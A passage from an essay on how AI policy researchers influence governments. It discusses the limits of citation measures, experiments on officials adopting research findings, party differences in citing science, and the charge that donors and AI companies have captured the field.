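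Citation counts would miss RAND's drafts for Executive Order 14110, because the order cites no research. They could also include a footnote in a witness's testimony even if no senator read it. Self-reports tend to overstate influence, because institutes write annual reports partly for donors and have little reason to list briefings that changed nothing.

### Whether officials act on what they read

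Experiments can test influence more directly. The economists Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters than the other municipalities. Because the group was chosen at random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the research.

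Even simple measures often fail to spread. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 73 trials of small changes to public communications in 30 American cities, and the cities adopted the tested change in only 27 per cent of cases. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. Cities were much more likely to change a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, unlike AI licensing, but this finding may help explain why SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents that the largest developers were already writing.

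Citation rates also differ by party. Alexander Furnas, who also worked on *Sci2Pol*, reported with Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang in *Science* in 2025 that documents from Democratic-led congressional committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-led ones. Left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. The study covered all areas of policy from 1995 to 2021, so the difference may not be the same for AI. If it is similar, citations will understate any influence researchers have on Republicans, who controlled both chambers during the moratorium fight.

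### The charge of capture

Critics think the field's donors and the AI companies have captured it. Researchers depend on a few foundations for money, and many may later want a job at a company they study. GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the destinations of its 2025 fellows. Two of its five board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, used to sit on OpenAI's board.

The usual reply is that all researchers get funding from somewhere, so they should disclose it and make their arguments in public. The critics have funders too. Strauss and colleagues, for example, thank the Omidyar Network, among others, for supporting their study of corporate influence. Anyone can compare Arnold and Bullock's memo with the text of the bill, and the source of funding does not affect whether a reading of the Byrd Rule is sound.

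This is a good answer for published work but a much weaker one for private drafts and briefings, which outsiders cannot check, and for subjects that nobody funds. A foundation that cares mainly about catastrophe can fund only honest researchers and still leave Congress with many experts on biological weapons and few on chatbot addiction.

The results count against the strongest version of the charge. Congress never passed the licensing regime that Raji feared, and the executive order that RAND helped to draft lasted less than 15 months. Donors have had more success in getting people they support into government, most clearly with the chip controls. Governments could deal with much of the problem by publishing the drafts they receive from outside organisations and naming who paid for the work. If the White House had done this in 2023, anyone could now compare RAND's text with section 4 of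 the order.
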